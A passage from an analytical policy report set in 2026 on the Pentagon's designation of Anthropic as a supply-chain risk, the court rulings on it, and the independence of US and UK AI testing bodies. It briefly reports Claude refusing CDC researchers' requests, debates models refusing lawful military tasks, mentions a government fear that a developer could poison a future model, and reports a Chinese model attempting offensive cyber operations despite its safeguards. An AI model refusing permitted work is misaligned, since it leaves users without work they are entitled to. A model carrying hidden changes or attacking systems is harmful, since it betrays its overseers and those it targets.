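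Michael cited older limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. The comparison partly supports him, since the United States restricted exports of encryption software for decades. But it relaxed most of those limits around 2000, after years of industry opposition and court challenges.

The administration has a serious case for acting under existing law. A dangerous ability can become public within days of a release, and Congress had already used the 2018 Act to give the executive a way to control emerging technologies. Lutnick used that power on two products and lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix. A permanent licensing system would have burdened every developer, including those whose models posed no comparable risk. Michael said people could count on Trump to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

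Cato objects to the lack of limits on this power. The government has not published criteria for when a model is too dangerous or a company has failed to cooperate. It does not have to explain its decisions publicly, and companies have no set way to appeal them. Cato fears that this or a later president could invoke a safety risk against a developer whose models seem "too woke", and that the public would have to take the government's word for it. Cato also sees Michael's statement as possible jawboning, because companies negotiating under such a threat are not acting voluntarily.

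A company can sue even though the executive need not publish its reasons, as Legion LegalTech did. Secrecy makes such a case harder to win, but Cato goes too far when it argues that companies can't turn to the courts. The rest of Cato's objection is stronger, and Anthropic, which wants stricter regulation than Cato does, made much the same complaint in June.

The need for speed can justify issuing an order before fully explaining it, but it is a weaker reason for having no published criteria months later. Officials could describe the level of capability that concerns them while keeping the details of a jailbreak secret. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could do this under existing law by publishing a control in a category meant for new technologies, once it knows which technical features concern it. Every developer would then face the same threshold.

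Companies sometimes cooperate without being threatened. In early December 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #197*). The companies and the government had a shared interest, since nearly every company depends on encryption. Voluntary cooperation is harder to secure when the government asks companies to delay a profitable product.

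Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, which listed five things legislation should include. Engadget expected the new Democratic majorities to investigate what technology companies had done over the previous two years. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the Commerce Department for the records behind its June decision.

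## What happens when a developer limits how the military may use its models?

After Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon also formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. A federal court in California ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington applied a different law to the same events and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company.

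### What the government bought, and on what terms

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered work to build AI into the department's operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support Top Secret work.

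Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only language models that aim for truthful and ideologically neutral answers, and to write those conditions into their contracts. If an agency ended a contract because a model broke the conditions, the supplier would pay to have it removed. The order allowed exceptions for national security systems and did not govern what companies sold to the public. But a developer that sells much the same model to everyone may find it simplest to train that model to the government's standard.

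By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use its models for several purposes forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Both exclusions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

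The exclusions also left many military uses unrestricted. In a June 2026 interview, Dario Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated either exclusion. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children.

### The "any lawful use" term

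In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. Officials said the company would first have to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his staff to write an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model in any legal way, even if the developer's own policy forbids it.

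Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei explained why in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet control autonomous weapons reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI had enabled kinds of monitoring that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

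The objection to autonomous weapons could no longer apply as models improve. The objection to surveillance is more political, because it would forbid some surveillance that Congress has left legal. The Pentagon therefore had stronger grounds to resist a supplier's limits on surveillance than its limits on autonomous weapons.

In January Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the term.

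He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

Trump responded on social media the next afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude for payroll.

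Civilian agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic the same day. The government and Anthropic each accused the other of bringing politics into a defence contract. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, said it stood with the president in rejecting attempts to "politicize" national security work. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

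The formal paperwork followed the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael also sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### An adversary, or any person

Hegseth used two laws at once. Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the laws support separate designations, which is why the company had to bring two cases. The 2018 law gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic filed there and in the California district court on 9 March.

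| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for executive agencies generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product or the information on it |
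| Main safeguards | Consultation, a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Advance notice and a chance to respond, with room for urgent national security cases |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

The difference in wording matters because Anthropic had refused openly. Few people would call an American company with a Top Secret clearance an "adversary" merely for rejecting a contract term. "Any person" plainly includes Anthropic, so the dispute under the 2018 law was about which conduct the law covers.

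### Judge Lin: punishment for speech

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and granted a permanent injunction.

Lin's most important finding concerned free speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have responded the same way without that speech. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

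The history also weakened the government's case. The Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for about two years and had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the February deadline. Officials announced the penalties one day after Amodei's public refusal.

Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Michael had pursued a contract after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

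Hegseth's two threats were less contradictory than Lin suggested, because a military that depends on a product has reason both to want guaranteed access and to worry about who controls it. But dependence on Claude cannot explain why he tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that order.

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update,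 and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

She read the 2010 law as a defence against covert sabotage, so it did not cover a supplier that openly insists on certain terms. She also found that Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract himself, although Pentagon rules assign the assessment to the department's intelligence chief. Because Anthropic is an American company and no emergency had been proven, it also had a constitutional right to see the accusations and answer them before the government acted.

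At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another company. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company's argument was too thin.

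### The D.C. Circuit: a contract dispute

The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of Anthropic from the start, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges traced the designation to the company's refusal, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

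At the oral argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, stressed that AI models are unpredictable. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

The court decided the case on 25 September by the same 2 to 1 split. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department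 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the manipulation must be malicious, because the words follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in a list. The majority read "manipulate" more neutrally, as meaning "arrange, operate, or control". In the majority's view, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage from the company's later petition that appears in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A developer arranges a model's behavior by training it, and that training could lead the model to refuse a military task. The court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it.

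Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required the same kind of malicious intent as the 2010 law, and so did not permit the exclusion. Her reading fits a statute about sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's reading also has some support, because Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

The factual basis for the majority's ruling is less convincing. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. On the military operation, Lin found only that an unnamed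 Anthropic executive had "questioned" Claude's use in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. An article on the legal site Mondaq reports that the majority called the omission harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges cited urgency, because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic later got a chance to respond but did not change Hegseth's mind.

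### Can both courts be right?

The rulings are compatible on the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that the 2010 law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that the 2018 law has no such requirement.

The two courts disagree on free speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements and that the government had acted against the company. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the statements and the government's action, because in its view Hegseth acted over the rejected contract term. Michael's memorandum gives each court some support, since he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms and rose further as the company spoke to the press.

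The two courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law. A company that had quietly refused the term might well have lost its Pentagon business, but it would have been much less likely to lose its customers at the Treasury and the State Department as well. The contract dispute can therefore explain the narrow exclusion, but the wider measures look like retaliation.

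On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it had reversed its panels' pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

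Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Her injunction was still in force after the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

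The government's main argument is that a company that adds its own prohibitions gains influence over military operations that no voter gave it. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress passes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can enforce them. Hegseth described the issue as a choice between the American people and "unelected tech executives".

There is also a practical argument against such limits. A commander who plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that it will work. If the model refuses a lawful request during a battle, soldiers could die before anyone finds out why. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. If that is accurate, no commander could sensibly rely on such an arrangement when a missile is minutes away.

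The America First Policy Institute, a research group close to Trump, accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects when a supplier sells the military an essential tool but keeps control over some of the tool's lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty such control creates.

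These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but weaker reasons for what it did next. It could have let its contracts lapse, with Anthropic's help, and bought from a competitor. *D.C. Circuit Review*, an administrative law column in Notice & Comment, remarked that the department had instead turned to a rarely used statute.

The government replied that declining to buy Claude would not be enough, because the model could still reach the military inside another contractor's product. This is a real problem, since many companies build on models they did not make. But ordinary procurement rules already restrict large subcontracts with barred suppliers, although they exempt off-the-shelf products. Lin noted that Michael never raised the concern in his memorandum.

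The argument about lives also confuses contract terms with model refusals. Anthropic's exclusions were contract terms and could not make Claude Gov refuse anything. Refusals come from training, so a model can refuse a lawful request even if its developer has accepted an "any lawful use" term. The term gives the Pentagon a basis for demanding that the developer fix such refusals, but only testing can show how often they occur. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company, which counts against the view that the dispute was only about a contract term.

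Unreliable weapons can also get people killed. Amodei warned that an autonomous weapon run by Claude might kill the wrong people. Anthropic knows its model's failures better than most customers do, so the Pentagon has an interest in hearing that warning, even though it is free to discount it.

Anthropic's position on surveillance is harder to defend as a general principle. If a practice is dangerous but legal, Congress is the proper body to forbid it, and a company's refusal protects Americans only until a competitor agrees, as OpenAI did within hours.

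### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Sam Altman said officials had accepted OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published permits use for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The company soon added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

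OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore largely restates duties that the military already has. Anthropic's limit would have applied even to uses that the law and Pentagon policy allowed. That difference probably explains why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's principles and reject Anthropic's, although the two sounded much alike.

OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. In his message to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, and his criticism applies at least as well to a contractual promise that Anthropic could not monitor. A working filter can stop a forbidden request, but if it can block requests during an operation, it also carries the kind of risk that the D.C. Circuit accepted as a reason to exclude Claude.

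Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth's January instruction covered every contract for AI services, so Google and xAI faced the same demand. Both reportedly accepted lawful-use terms for classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did share those concerns, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

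### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Lin's injunction prevented the worst of the damage, and the government argued in court that Anthropic's revenue growth from April to June showed its reputation had not suffered.

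The surviving exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. According to Mondaq, a contractor does not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. The ban then covers only work done under the contract, so the company can generally keep using Claude for unrelated business if it can document the separation. Steptoe reported that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Officials had nevertheless suggested that the ban also covered some systems not used for contract work, which may exceed their powers.

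The majority's reading of "manipulate" matters more to AI developers than these details. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so that reading could also cover OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government accepted in the California case that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. An agency head would still have to find that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the D.C. Circuit quickly dismissed Anthropic's objections on that point.

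The ruling could also affect suppliers outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics company becomes a supply-chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. Anthropic makes the same complaint in its petition, saying the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The complaint is somewhat overstated, because courts can still review whether a designation is reasonable, and the logistics company isn't obviously manipulating a product. But in the D.C. Circuit, which hears these petitions, a designation no longer requires a hostile motive.

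A developer negotiating with the Pentagon now has good reason to settle its limits before the military depends on its model, and to keep any disagreement private. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential. Lin's ruling protects a supplier that criticises the government, but it does not require the Pentagon to keep buying from that supplier.

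## How independent are the government bodies that test frontier models?

Neither the US testing centre nor its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is independent in law. Each is part of a government department and relies on developers' consent to test unreleased models. They differ more in practice. The British institute has about eight times the American centre's regular budget, and developers' safety documents report faults it found in their models. In 2026 the White House removed one of the American centre's directors, reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and began supervising its senior staff.

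A testing body is independent to the extent that it can reach an unwelcome result and disclose it without losing its money, its leaders or its access to the next model. Five conditions make that more likely:

- a legal mandate, so that a minister can't abolish the body or rewrite its task alone;
- secure funding, which officials can't cut in response to a finding;
- protected leadership, so that a director can disagree with the government and keep the job;
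- access to models that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill;
- freedom to publish, except for details that would help an attacker.

A body can meet these conditions and still be part of the government. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI testing with the work of the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. That agency is part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress gave it legal powers over carmakers. The US testing centre has no such powers over AI developers.

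### A mandate that any administration can rewrite

The US centre began in November 2023 as part of Biden's AI policy and never had a founding statute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House staff, where she had been a "driving force" behind Biden's executive order, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO*. She said her first priority would be the tasks the order gave to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre. These ties to Biden's White House gave Republicans some reason to see the centre as part of a Democratic programme. Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 took away much of the centre's mandate but left it in place.

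On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had held back innovators under the guise of national security. The German Marshall Fund noted that the institute's mission changed from advancing "the science of AI safety" to evaluating and enhancing "U.S. innovation".

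Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp break with the Biden years. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the core role as more or less the same, and the list of tasks supports that view. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign systems more closely, including for hidden back doors. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan added a more political task, testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

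The centre was renamed a second time after Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. By mid-October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defined the new term as the technologies that the law already called AI. The new name therefore did not by itself change what the centre tests.

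None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. In January 2026 the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked a House subcommittee to give AI evaluation a durable basis in law (*Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). In late June the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's existing tasks into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but it would protect the director only if Congress added a rule against dismissal. The administration considers many such rules unconstitutional.

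### A small budget

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, out of about $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer. NIST was already short of cash in April 2024, before Trump returned to office, and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out key parts of Biden's order, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024).

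The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules then allowed. A broader draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

Testing is also becoming harder because many models now run as agents that carry out a long series of steps by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told Associated Press that older tests looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a test can miss a serious mistake along the way. The centre has respected experts, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led a safety research team at OpenAI. But a few researchers can't examine every step that every new agent takes.

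### Two directors gone in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House made him resign after four days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought he was forced out because of the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people.

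Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, which is a reasonable argument for caution about appointing him. But he could have stayed out of decisions about the company. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer, and Christiano kept his post despite his years at OpenAI.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported his departure on 21 July. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A Democratic congressman later wrote in a letter that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both men, but the evidence is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting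 head and still held both jobs in November.

### Access by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials then told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished the June executive order, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. The removal made it harder for the public to tell what each company had agreed to, though it doesn't show that the companies withdrew their models.

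Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse a test or narrow it. No law requires the company or other parts of the government to act on the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted private evaluators, but the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. A public body at least does not depend on the developer for fees. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies choose their own testers.

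After June, companies had a reason besides goodwill to cooperate with government testers. When Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, the company promised testers early access to some future models, and he kept the power to bring the controls back. Because that power belongs to Lutnick, the centre can't use it to get a model that he doesn't want tested.

OpenAI has lobbied for the centre to have more money and responsibility. This may reflect respect for the centre's staff, whom the company called capable of sophisticated testing. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer the centre, a civilian unit that cannot block a release, to security officials who might try to delay one. The company's support is therefore weak evidence that the centre is independent of the industry.

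### What the centre may publish

In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented Trump's executive order, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. The order put security agencies in charge of a classified testing process. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans.

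Some secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws to work out which model to use and how. But a general halt to publication also hides low-risk results, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, also objected. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the National Security Agency, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Members of Congress were therefore asking about the halt before August, the month the Associated Press gives.

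The halt was only partial. On 17 July the government released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. The centre judged GLM-5.2 to be roughly as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Later that month the American and British testers jointly reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Both reports criticise Chinese products, so they don't show that the centre is still free to publicly criticise an American one.

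Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the centre no longer published findings about propaganda and censorship. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its capabilities, safeguards and security, but not propaganda or censorship. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials considerable discretion. Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the block on the centre's reports and the departure of both directors.

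There is no public evidence that officials have altered the centre's findings, though critics told the Associated Press they feared this could happen under White House supervision. The evidence that officials have withheld findings is stronger, but much of it comes from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's June report. Budd and Khanna both cite that report, so their letters do not independently confirm the order to stop. No one has publicly identified a specific test result that officials suppressed.

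Outsiders have had little success learning more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in autumn 2026 the administration refused to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some of the secrecy is older. In 2024 NIST founded a consortium on AI safety measurement, which grew to about 280 organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name that month.

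### Closer to the president

On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns was removed.

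The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The October report relied on serving officials, one of whom defended the plan. Because people on different sides described similar arrangements, the basic claim is fairly credible, though the exact terms are unclear.

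The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Instead, it issued a statement referring to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. In October the White House official had given a more direct reason, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

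Supporters of the move also argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and events in June and July make their case reasonable. Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to cut off access to Anthropic's model, even though the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, without including the centre, according to NDTV. A tester that reports directly to the White House might at least be consulted before such decisions.

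But the officials who hear the findings first could also withhold them. They would supervise the people producing the evidence while deciding whether to restrict or protect a company. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because it may leave no record of what the officials asked the centre to do. A formal reporting line with a duty to publish would reduce this risk. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

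Staff changes at the White House add to the uncertainty. Cairncross lost his job in November, and a person familiar with the change said Trump thought he lacked the credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, became acting cyber director, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November. If the October plan still stands, Clayton and Kratsios now supervise the centre's senior officials.

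### The UK AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, dropping the word "safety" before the United States did. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry and has no founding statute, so ministers can change its mission again.

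The British institute has much more money than the American centre. Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are consistent if the first counts only the centre's regular $10 million and the second also includes the loan. Both would then imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

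The British institute's leaders are also close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. If working for a head of government were enough to compromise a tester, the British institute would be compromised too. But there is no public sign that ministers have removed its director over where they used to work, or stopped its reports.

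The institute has no regulatory powers and relies on agreements with developers for early access. The American and British bodies agreed in April 2024 to work together, as FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported, and still have an agreement to share research and testing. Most of the leading models that Britain tests come from American companies, so British ministers have less reason to shield the developers from criticism, but also less power to make them cooperate.

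| Condition | US testing centre | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
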